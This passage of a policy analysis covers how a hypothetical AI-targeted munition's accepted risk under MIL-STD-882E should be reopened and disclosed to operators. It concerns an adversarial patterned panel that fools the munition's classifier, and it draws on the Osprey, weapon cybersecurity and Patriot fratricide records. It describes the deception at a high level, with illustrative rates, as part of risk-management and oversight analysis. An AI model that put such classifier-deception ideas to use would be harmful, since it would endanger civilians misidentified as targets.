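The official's acceptance of the risk, which lets troops use the munition, has no expiry date. Under MIL-STD-882E, it holds until someone finds a new hazard or learns that the official misjudged a known one. That may take years for a mechanical fault, but a single event can immediately make the panel's risk rating wrong.

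### What reopens an acceptance

Two paragraphs of MIL-STD-882E set slightly different conditions for renewed acceptance. Under paragraph 4.3.7, an official must accept the revised risk whenever mishap reports, user feedback, experience with similar systems or other sources show that the risk is higher or lower than the program estimated. Paragraph 4.3.8 requires renewed acceptance only for a new hazard or a higher risk *level*.

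The difference matters because each probability level covers a wide range. Under the standard's sample levels, the attempt rate for the panel could rise 250-fold, from one flight in 50,000 to one in 200, and the panel's risk would still be 1D and Serious. Under paragraph 4.3.7, the program would have to take this increase back to the official. A program that relied on paragraph 4.3.8 could keep the earlier acceptance.

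According to Gill, an acceptance is also limited from the start to a given configuration, operating conditions and environment. An official who accepts the risk of flying the munition over empty trucks on a test range has not accepted the risk of using it in a war. The program must give the government the configuration and supporting documents for each acceptance, to keep for the life of the system, so investigators can compare the munition the official approved with the one that hit the truck.

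After fielding, the program office needs procedures for telling its risk staff about changes. The standard lists changes to interfaces, users, hardware, software, missions, mishap data and system health data. It doesn't list changes in the enemy, but the list is open-ended. A program should add them for an adversarial weakness, because most of the events that would reopen the panel's acceptance leave the munition unchanged.

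| Event | What it changes | Ground for a new acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a panel design that works | The attempt rate | New information about a known hazard |
| The enemy captures a munition | The attempt rate, and probably the 40%, because the enemy can test patterns on the real classifier | New information about a known hazard |
| Developers retrain the classifier | The 40%, up or down | New software configuration |
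| The munition moves to a new theatre | Possibly everything: the enemy, the vehicles, the light and the operators' workload | New environment |
| The munition hits a truck with a panel beside it | The estimated attempt rate | Mishap report, unless officials class the strike as enemy action |

Retraining is the only one of these events that the program fully controls, and it could be the most frequent. Developers might release a new version every month, and each one is a new configuration against which the panel's success rate is unknown. Measuring that rate as before would take another 400 passes each time. An update meant to improve the classifier could still raise the risk, because a classifier that has learned to resist one pattern may be more easily fooled by another.

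### How a rating can change in a day

Suppose that when the official signed, analysts saw only one chance in fifty that the enemy knew the trick. As in the earlier model of the enemy's choice, an enemy who knows it uses panels with probability 0.5 and puts them beside one vehicle in four. The attempt rate is then

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0025,

and the chance of a mishap is 0.0025 × 0.10 = 0.00025. The panel is 1D, a Serious risk.

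The next morning, a video appears online with a panel design that anyone can print. The analysts now assume that the enemy knows the trick, so the attempt rate becomes

1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

The chance of a mishap rises fifty-fold, to 0.0125, even though the munition, its software and its test results have not changed. The panel is now rated 1B, a High risk, which needs a more senior official's signature.

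If units fly the munition 40 times a day, the old rate implies one mistaken strike every 100 days and the new rate one every two days. If flights continued during a month-long wait for a new acceptance, there would be about 15 mistaken strikes. The standard doesn't allow flights to continue without a new signature, but it sets no deadline for reassessing the risk, and the old rating stays in the log until someone reassesses it.

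Gill describes two ways to handle a risk that has risen after fielding. Commanders can ground the fleet, which users generally find unacceptable because they need it for their missions. Or the official can accept the higher risk for a specified period while the program pays for a repair and immediately introduces warnings, procedures and training. The second option suits a part that a factory can replace. The program has no complete repair for the panel, so the weakness could remain when the period ends, and the official would face the same choice again.

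A program could prepare for this by writing its assumptions into the acceptance. The official might sign on the condition that the acceptance lapses if the enemy captures a munition or analysts raise the attempt rate to 0.01 or more. Commanders would then know which events should stop the flights, and nobody would have to argue about it while units waited to use the weapon.

### Known risks on the V-22 Osprey

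Military aviation has a detailed record of how long known risks can last. The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four Osprey crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. On 12 December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys and maintains the Navy's aircraft, each published a review of the Osprey.

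GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 28 unresolved Serious and Medium risks in the aircraft's systems as of June 2025. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years. Air Force Times (2025) breaks down 26 of the 28 into eight Serious risks with a median age of 10 years and 18 Medium risks with a median age of nearly nine.

NAVAIR's list is longer. It contains 13 Serious risks, 12 rated I-D and one rated II-C, and another 16 risks rated I-E, according to The Air Current (2025), an aviation news outlet. I-D and I-E correspond to 1D and 1E in MIL-STD-882E, with the probability measured per flight hour. GAO left out six risks common to all military aviation, such as bird strikes, which may explain part of the difference. NAVAIR also found that the Osprey's potentially catastrophic risks had been unresolved for more than 10 years on average, compared with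 six years for the Navy's other aircraft, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025).

An unresolved risk isn't necessarily an accepted one. In *Osprey Aircraft*, her testimony to Congress on GAO's findings, Moldafsky (2026) reported that the program office had identified 79 risk assessments since 2010. It had closed 45 and was monitoring 15 for trends. Another 19 were open, meaning that nobody had yet analysed the risk or responded with a mitigation. She described only the six general aviation risks as accepted for the life of the program. NAVAIR's list also includes some accepted risks with mitigations in place. The totals therefore measure how long known risks last, but can't show what share of accepted risks later killed someone.

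### A gear that cracked before anyone signed

Impurities in the steel can crack the gears that drive the Osprey's rotors. The problem dates to 2006, but the program office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A cracked gear had already brought down an Air Force Osprey off Japan in November 2023, killing eight people.

The program had studied the problem before the crash. In January 2025, The Air Current reported that investigators had faulted the program for not telling the aircraft's operators what earlier assessments had found. Crews apparently flew for years with a risk that engineers had described but no official had formally accepted.

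The next reassessment was much faster. Another gear failed in November 2024, this time without a crash, and the services paused flights in early December. NAVAIR had a new assessment by 17 December and announced a return to flight on 20 December, with extra restrictions on aircraft whose gearboxes had flown few hours. Marine, Air Force and Navy commanders signed acknowledgments of the assessment. So the services can reconsider a risk within weeks when a failure is obvious and the aircraft are already grounded. On the morning after the video, the munition's failure would not be obvious, and the munition would not yet have been withdrawn from use.

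The assessment, which was not public, put the rate of catastrophic gear failures at up to 7.45 per million flight hours. The observed rate was 3.75, counting the crash and two near misses in about 800,000 hours. NAVAIR expected purer steel to cut the likelihood by 85%. That would lower the higher estimate to about 1.1, still just above the limit of one per million, so the risk would stay I-D "for the foreseeable future". A better gear could therefore make flying much safer without changing the rating. Similarly, retraining could reduce the panel's success rate, but not by enough to reach the next level.

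The gears that failed work in a group of five, and engineers had assumed the others could carry the load if one cracked. Ground tests after the crash showed that a single cracked gear could cause a catastrophic failure in as little as five minutes. The munition's program makes a similar assumption when it counts the operator as an independent safeguard. If a field incident showed that operators were mostly following the label, the official would have accepted the risk on a false premise, even if the enemy had behaved as predicted.

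A second fault can make the clutch slip and then re-engage with a violent surge of power. The program first observed this in 2010 and rated it I-D. It redesigned the clutch and updated its guidance and simulators, but NAVAIR found that the program office did not fully understand the failure and had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023. A crash in June 2022 killed five Marines. Developers who retrain a classifier without knowing why an adversarial panel fools it could likewise record a mitigation that does little.

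### How much harm the known risks did

Known risks led to catastrophic outcomes in five of the Osprey's 12 most serious mishaps over four years, according to NAVAIR findings quoted in Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). There was no way to track whether anyone acted on earlier reviews of the aircraft in 2001, 2009 and 2017. Full repairs for the gear and clutch problems will take until 2033 or 2034.

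The V-22 Joint Program Office claims in *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) that it has eliminated 29 catastrophic risks since 2006 and downgraded five Serious ones. NAVAIR (2025) also reaffirmed that the aircraft is airworthy under its current controls. Military Times (2025) agrees with the Osprey's defenders that the Marine Corps version has a lower mishap rate than fleet averages. GAO found the opposite in nearly every year from 2015 to 2024, but it combined the two most serious classes of accident, and the defenders may have been using a different measure.

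NAVAIR's more general criticism was that the risks had accumulated. The command checks an aircraft's airworthiness rigorously at the start but doesn't regularly reassess whether all the risks discovered since then are tolerable together. MIL-STD-882E has a similar limitation, because its risk levels apply to one hazard at a time. If the munition had 12 separate weaknesses, each with a 0.0005 chance of killing someone on a flight, each would be rated Serious. The combined chance would be about 0.006, which would be High for a single hazard, but no official would have to formally accept the combined risk.

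### What the services and crews told one another

GAO found that the three services that fly the Osprey did not routinely share safety information with each other. The program office and the services had not proactively shared reports of hazards and accidents with units in the other services. They also held no joint conference on the aircraft and its emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025. They held one in May 2025 but had no formal plan for another.

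Better information can change what crews do, as it did with warnings about metal chips in the gearbox oil. Before the crash off Japan, the Air Force advised crews to land as soon as practical after three such warnings in one flight. The crew that crashed had flown for 49 minutes after its first warning. Afterwards, crews had to land as soon as practical after the first warning and stay within 30 minutes of a landing place.

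NAVAIR recommended briefing the fleet's users every year on all open risks, their temporary mitigations and the plans for fixing them. The Air Current lists this recommendation as carried out. The Department of Defense agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, which cover sharing, oversight and the handling of risks, but all five were still open in July 2026.

A yearly briefing is reasonable for a risk from a gear but too slow for one from an adversarial panel. If an Army unit's munition hit a truck beside such a panel, a Marine unit facing the same enemy would need to know by the next day.

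### Weapons that kept known cyber vulnerabilities

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison than gears in one respect, because it involves an opponent. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported that nearly all major weapon programs operationally tested between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could compromise their missions. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day.

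Known vulnerabilities often went unrepaired. Lawfare's *Summary* of the report describes a test in which administrators had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities that earlier testers had identified. Some delays had good reasons. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complex. GAO noted that a faulty patch could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. Some deployed weapons could receive updates only when they returned to particular locations. GAO concluded that some weapons were operating with known vulnerabilities, possibly for long periods.

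The report also describes an attitude that resembles the exclusion reading of MIL-STD-882E. Test officials said that many people in the department had not believed cybersecurity applied to weapons. Until about 2014, program offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments by arguing that they had no cybersecurity requirements. A program with no requirement about deceptive patterns could use the same argument to avoid testing for panels.

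In a March 2021 follow-up, GAO examined five major weapon programs and found better protection than in 2018, but three of the five had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, according to Air Force Times (2021). GAO also found that only the Air Force, of the four services it reviewed, had service-wide guidance on how to define such requirements and put them into contracts. After fielding, a contractor may have no duty to fix a weakness that the contract never mentioned. For the munition, the government might have to negotiate and pay for retraining after the video appeared, while the weapon was in use.

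Independent testers may also be less able to find such problems now. Staff cuts since May 2025 limit how deeply and widely the Pentagon's operational test office can oversee weapon programs, according to GAO (June 2026).

### What carries over to an AI weakness

The Osprey and the cyber tests suggest that if a known weakness is expensive to fix and commanders need the system, the weakness may last for years and the people exposed to it may hear about it late. Nothing about AI makes this less likely. The munition's program would face the same competition for money and the same reluctance to ground a useful weapon.

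The comparison is weaker on how the risk changes over time. The Osprey's engineers had 20 gear failures to study and could estimate a rate from the amount of steel in the critical gears. Publicity doesn't make gears crack more often, so that estimate may still be roughly right after ten years. An old estimate for the panel mostly reflects what the enemy didn't know at the time. A record like the Osprey's, with a median age of nine years, would therefore be worse for adversarial weaknesses than for gears.

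Telling every Osprey crew about the gears can only help them, except for some operational details that NAVAIR keeps secret. A warning about the panel would help every munition operator spot it, but each extra copy gives the enemy another chance to learn that the trick works.

Attackers exploit cyber vulnerabilities too, and a published method can spread among them in a day. But a software patch can close a particular hole, while retraining usually leaves some version of the weakness. The administrators who had fixed one vulnerability out of 20 had a fairly clear list of work to do. For the panel, the program may have to choose between a partial repair and another acceptance each time the enemy finds a new pattern.

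Neither record includes an AI weakness that an official accepted under MIL-STD-882E. Such an acceptance could exist without the public knowing. The December 2024 gear assessment became known because journalists saw a copy, and an assessment that explained how to fool a weapon would probably have tighter protection.

### A proposed program for reporting AI incidents

On 27 May 2026, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a Department of Defense program that would collect some of the missing information. The program would report, track, analyse and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The proposal was part of H.R. 8800, the draft defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the program the first of its kind and notes that no federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

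The draft covers two kinds of report:

- **Incidents**, in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse.
- **Vulnerabilities**, meaning exploitable weaknesses or systemic problems that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system's integrity, create safety risks or lead to unauthorized behaviour.

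The panel would count as a vulnerability as soon as testers found it, because an enemy could exploit it and it creates a safety risk. Nobody would first have to decide whether harm caused by an enemy is a mishap. A strike on a truck would then probably count as an incident, since the operator didn't intend it.

Members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any level could make protected reports, but it is unclear who would have to report. The secretary of defense would name an official to run the program, with procedures to protect classified and proprietary information. A contractor that reported in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley considers this protection weaker than contractors may hope for, because the department could still act if it had another reason. The firm also expects that some contractors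 might hesitate to share unfinished models if that led to broad reporting of the models' weaknesses.

The munition would benefit most from faster and wider reporting. A report from one unit could alert every program that uses a similar classifier, and a central count of panels would give analysts better evidence for the attempt rate. But Wiley describes no link to risk acceptance. Unless the department added one, the official running the program could receive a report of a panel without anyone updating the munition's rating in the hazard log.

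The proposal was still a draft when Wiley described it on 2 June 2026, two days before the full Armed Services Committee was due to amend the bill. It would create no duties unless Congress enacted it. The same subcommittee text proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which could lead to more frequent software changes and more occasions for a new acceptance.

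## Would operators be told?

The mandatory sections of MIL-STD-882E don't require anyone to tell operators that an official has accepted a known risk. The user representative must know about a Serious or High risk to concur with accepting it, but the unit commander and the operator watching the munition's camera depend on what the program puts into its manuals and training. If the program does warn them about the panel, it has to consider who else might read the warning.

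### What the rules give each audience

| Audience | MIL-STD-882E | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| User representative | Takes part in the safety process throughout the system's life and must concur on Serious and High risks | Not mentioned |
| Unit commander | Presumably part of the "user community", with which the program office must communicate effectively | Must understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including those an adversary can cause |
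| Operator | Gets warnings, procedures and training if the program chooses them as mitigations | Must have the same understanding, certified training and an interface that is easy to understand |

The user representative can be far removed from the unit. For fielding, the representative is a command or agency that the department designates when it sets requirements. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk. Soldiers who test the munition on a range may therefore have a closer representative than those who later use it in war.

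The hazard tracking system contains everything an operator might want to know about the panel. The Department of Defense requires both the contractor and the government to have access to it, "with appropriate controls on data management". That requirement gives individual soldiers no right to read it, and the program could use those controls to deny them access.

The duty to communicate with the user community is also narrower than it sounds, because its purpose is to "identify, and manage new hazards and modified risks". A commander could argue that managing a hazard requires knowing about it. But if the program found the panel before fielding and never changed its risk rating, it could reply that the hazard is not new and the risk is not modified. The 2023 amendments, as Hales lists them, add no duty to disclose.

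A contract can also require the standard's optional tasks, which include an analysis of operating and support hazards and a safety assessment report. Either would be a natural place to draft a warning, but the contractor delivers the results to the government, not to the crew.

### The low ranking of warnings and training

MIL-STD-882E ranks an alert on the operator's screen just above written warnings and training, which come last in its order of preference. This order is less clear-cut for the panel than for a mechanical hazard, because an alert works only if other software recognises the panel. If the pattern fools that software too, the operator gets no alert, but a printed warning still works.

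Under MIL-STD-882E, procedures and training "should include appropriate warnings and cautions". This is the closest the standard comes to requiring programs to tell operators about known weaknesses. "Should" is weaker than the "shall" the standard uses for firm requirements, and the program decides which warnings are appropriate.

Warnings and training shouldn't be the only protection against a hazard that could kill, so the munition's program would also need a retrained classifier or an image filter before it could reasonably rely on a warning in the manual.

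ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) objects more broadly that adversarial vulnerability is a design problem, not an operator problem. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system is fielded, so a certification process should reveal weaknesses before the government awards a contract. ARI is right that operators can't repair the classifier, but the munition's operators already stop three out of four mistaken attacks, so what they know still affects how many people die. ARI also wants certification to inform the military and Congress, but that would not by itself inform a crew.

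### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

Directive 3000.09 requires more than the safety standard. The military departments must periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions, "including as a result of possible adversary actions". They must also certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do. These duties also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so they would still apply to the munition's program if it avoided the senior review by making operators select every target.

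A program could teach operators the general limitation, that an enemy may deceive the classifier, without telling them about its particular weakness to panels, and argue that it had complied. Before fielding, the senior reviewers check that adequate training exists and that crews use it, but the directive doesn't require them to compare the training with the list of known weaknesses.

The Department of Defense also requires interfaces to give "transparent feedback on system status". This would help an operator notice a broken camera or a lost link. When the panel works, however, the camera, link and software all run normally, and the screen shows a launcher. An operator needs to know how reliable the label is, and the interface rules don't mention that.

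Recent practice may leave crews less well informed than the directive intends, because warnings go out of date if nobody watches for new patterns. KJZZ reported that in the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten military AI projects, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

According to ExecutiveGov, the counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 says that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which includes having training in place. But it also tells approvers to issue interim approvals while others finish the longer-term documentation, so a crew could receive a weapon before its full manual.

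### What usually reaches a crew

Crews usually learn about hazards from two kinds of document. In the Army, a unit receives a safety release before its soldiers first handle a system in a test or in training. It describes specific hazards and sets limits and precautions. The operator's manual contains warnings about death or injury, and cautions, mostly about damage to equipment. Both normally give instructions but little of the supporting evidence. A pilot might read that an engine can stall above a certain angle, but not how many test flights established this.

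Test reports contain that evidence, including rates, conditions and methods. They go mainly to the program and the officials who decide on fielding, and sensitive results often go into a classified annex. For the munition, the test report would contain the 40% and 25% figures and a photograph of the panel. Someone would have to decide how much of this to include in the manual.

It is easy to write a warning about an ordinary hazard, because the same sentence can state the danger and the remedy. But if a warning about the panel is specific enough to be useful, the enemy may also learn from it how to make such a panel.

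### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when test findings don't reach operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

According to Hawley's 2007 Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training, tactics or standing procedures. Hawley adds that either nobody told the users, or somebody did and they took little effective action.

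Crews instead worked in what Hawley describes as an organizational culture of "trusting the system without question", which grew stronger after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. An Army inquiry criticised the training as rote drills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had "atrophied".

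The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, reached similar conclusions. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that crews had been taught to trust the software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have little time to think. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called for more operator involvement and for changes to software, displays and training.

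The board also found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. This was unsurprising, because the same failures had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled by the lack of will to fix them. The people in those exercises knew about the failures, but that was evidently not enough to get them fixed.

The case is good evidence that a known weakness can stay in test reports while crews train to ignore it, but weaker evidence that a warning would have saved the three men. The board noted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and CNAS (2017) describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) also disputes how much crews could have done, tracing the accidents largely to choices that procurement officials and contractors made while developing the software. A crew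 with seconds to decide, inexperienced officers and a display built for missile attacks might have fired even after reading an accurate warning.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a ship-based air defence system, and treats training, processes and policy as influences on whether operators defer too readily to a machine. For the munition, this suggests a warning in the manual would achieve little if the rest of operators' training rewarded them for letting attacks proceed quickly.

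The Patriot crews also did not know how rarely a track was likely to be a real threat. That information would have been useful, and sharing it would not have compromised secrecy. The munition's program could tell operators what fraction of the vehicles in their area are launchers. If it is one in a thousand, a "launcher" label warrants a second check. An enemy who read this figure would learn nothing about the classifier.

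Patriot is an easier case than the panel in one important way. The system could misclassify an aircraft without anyone deceiving it, so a frank warning to crews would have given Iraq little to exploit.

### Why secrecy pulls the other way

US classification rules have long allowed officials to classify the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. A list of attacks that work against a fielded weapon is an obvious candidate. Only people with a sufficient clearance and a need to know could read it. If officials classify the panel's design as Top Secret and most operators have only Secret clearances, the program can't print it in the manual. Even at a lower classification, an enemy might capture or photograph any copy kept at a training school or forward base.

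Directive 3000.09 applies the department's existing rules on technology security and foreign disclosure to foreign sales of such weapons, and those rules may let an ally buy the munition without its list of weaknesses. The allied crew would then know only what the United States chose to pass on, although the panel would work just as well against their munition. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* shows how much such crews can depend on the United States. It is disputed whether a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter jet caused that incident, but the United States supplied the hardware and the training in either case. There is no public evidence that anyone withheld a warning.

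Classification also takes time. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo describes outdated classification procedures as "endangering" the department's mission. If a warning has to wait for a review, the unit could receive the munition before the warning.

A warning could be unclassified but withheld from the public, so that every crew could read it and nobody would post it online. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 has this status, according to NDTV. A classified warning could also have a "tear line", as some intelligence reports do. The text below the line leaves out sensitive details and can go to readers with lower clearances.

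### Three versions of the warning

The program could tell operators everything it knows about the panel. The warning in the munition's manual might then read:

> WARNING. A patterned panel beside a vehicle (see photograph) can make the classifier report a launcher. In tests this happened in 40% of passes, and in 85% when the sun was low. Operators failed to stop one in four of the mistaken attacks. Abort unless you can see a launch rail on the vehicle yourself.

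The best argument for this version is that the operator is the last person who can prevent the death and should have the best available evidence. A human can recognise a photographed pattern at a glance, and a commander who knows about the low sun can keep the munition on the ground at dawn and dusk. Disclosure also protects the crew's confidence in the program. V-22 crews flew for years without hearing what engineers had found about their aircraft's gears. If operators learn after a mistaken strike that the program had a photograph of the panel, they may not believe its next assurance.

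But a detailed warning can be too narrow. The enemy can change the pattern, and an operator who has memorised one photograph of it may relax when nothing in the image looks similar.

At the other extreme, the program could withhold the weakness and print only a general caution:

> CAUTION. The classifier can make mistakes. Confirm the target before the munition dives.

Withholding the warning makes most sense when the enemy doesn't know the trick, could copy it cheaply, and no repair would stop it. All three may be true of the panel. A leak would endanger people near every munition in the fleet, while the warning helps only on flights where the enemy has already put out a panel. The program could also reduce the danger without explaining it, for example by forbidding flights in low sun.

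Operators will probably skim this caution because almost any automated system could carry it. It would also be hard to reconcile with the directive's requirement that operators understand limitations an adversary can cause. If a mistaken strike followed, investigators would find that the program had measured how often operators miss the error but had given them only this general caution.

A third version describes the symptom and the response but not the method:

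> WARNING. The classifier can misidentify a truck as a launcher. The display shows no fault when this happens, and an enemy may be able to cause the error. Look for a launch rail before the dive. If you cannot see one, abort and report the time and place.

An operator can check a label without knowing why it is wrong. This text directs the operator's attention to the vehicle, so it still applies if the enemy changes the pattern. An enemy who captures the manual learns that the classifier can be fooled, which a competent enemy would assume anyway. The requested report also gives analysts data on how often the error occurs.

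It has weaknesses too. An operator may not be able to see the launch rail on a real launcher in a blurred image, and the enemy could add a length of pipe to a truck to imitate one. Some operators will also notice the danger later than they could have with a picture of the panel.

Training can partly make up for what operators are not told. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's recommendation that Patriot crews train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". A simulator for the munition could put a false "launcher" label on an ordinary truck without showing any panel. Operators would practise catching the error without learning how to cause it.

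The three versions could also go to different people. The user representative could receive the full text, since their concurrence means little if they haven't read it. A commander with the right clearance could receive the figures on low sun, and operators could be told the symptom and the response.

### Better decisions or only less trust?

A warning can reduce mistaken attacks by helping operators tell a truck from a launcher, or by making them doubt every label and abort more often. A test that counts only missed errors can't distinguish between these effects.

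In an experiment reported in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson, Pomranky and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even where that trust was unwarranted.

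This is a reason for caution about the full warning, since an operator who believes the classifier fails only because of panels may trust it too much when no panel is visible. However, the participants were students judging still pictures with nothing at stake, and the aid was far simpler than a modern classifier. The result identifies a danger to test for in real crews, but it does not show how large it is.

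The munition's program could run such a test by mixing mistaken attacks with correct ones and recording how often operators abort each. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying decisions under uncertainty, summarises how well people distinguish the two with a number called d′:

d′ = z(share of mistaken attacks stopped) − z(share of correct attacks stopped).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The results below are invented, apart from the 75% that the munition's operators already stop.

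| Warning given | Mistaken attacks stopped | Correct attacks stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 10% | 1.96 |
| One that only lowers trust | 90% | 25% | 1.96 |
| One that improves judgement | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

Both warnings cut the share of classifier errors that operators miss from 25% to 10%. Suppose the munition makes 1,000 flights, with a panel present on 50 and a correct attack on a launcher under way on another 500. The classifier mistakes 20 trucks for launchers. With no warning, operators let 5 of those mistaken attacks through and wrongly stop 50 correct ones. With either warning, they let only 2 mistaken attacks through. But operators who only trust the label less stop 125 correct attacks, so preventing 3 mistaken strikes leaves 75 more launchers free to fire. Operators with better judgement still stop only 50 correct attacks.

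A program that wants to know whether the symptom version works as well as the photograph should therefore test both and report both columns. Neither version would change who has to sign. With missed errors at 10%, the chance of a mishap if the enemy tries is 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. At an attempt rate of 0.05, the overall chance of a mishap is 0.002, which is still Occasional probability and High risk.

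### How much secrecy is worth

The same figures show when a leak would outweigh the benefit of a warning. In the earlier example, analysts saw one chance in fifty that the enemy knew the trick, and an enemy who knew it would put a panel beside one vehicle in eight on average. With no warning, the chance of a mishap on a flight was 0.00025. If *k* is the chance that the enemy knows, then with a warning that cuts missed errors to 10% it becomes

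*k* × 0.125 × 0.04 = 0.005*k*.

The two are equal when *k* is 0.05, so the warning reduces the danger as long as circulating it doesn't raise the chance that the enemy knows from 2% to more than 5%. The full version, with its photograph, could plausibly exceed that limit if thousands of copies went out. The symptom version is much less likely to, because a captured copy doesn't contain the pattern.

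Once the video with the printable panel appears, the enemy knows about the weakness, so *k* is 1 whatever the program does, and withholding a warning from operators no longer protects anything. A warning would then cut mistaken strikes from about one every two days to one every five days.

This favours starting with the symptom version and keeping the full version ready. The program could write the full version before fielding, agree with the classification authorities on what would trigger its release, and arrange for allied crews to receive it on the same day. Neither MIL-STD-882E nor the directive requires such a plan. Without one, the program would have to start a classification review after the video was online, while units were still flying.
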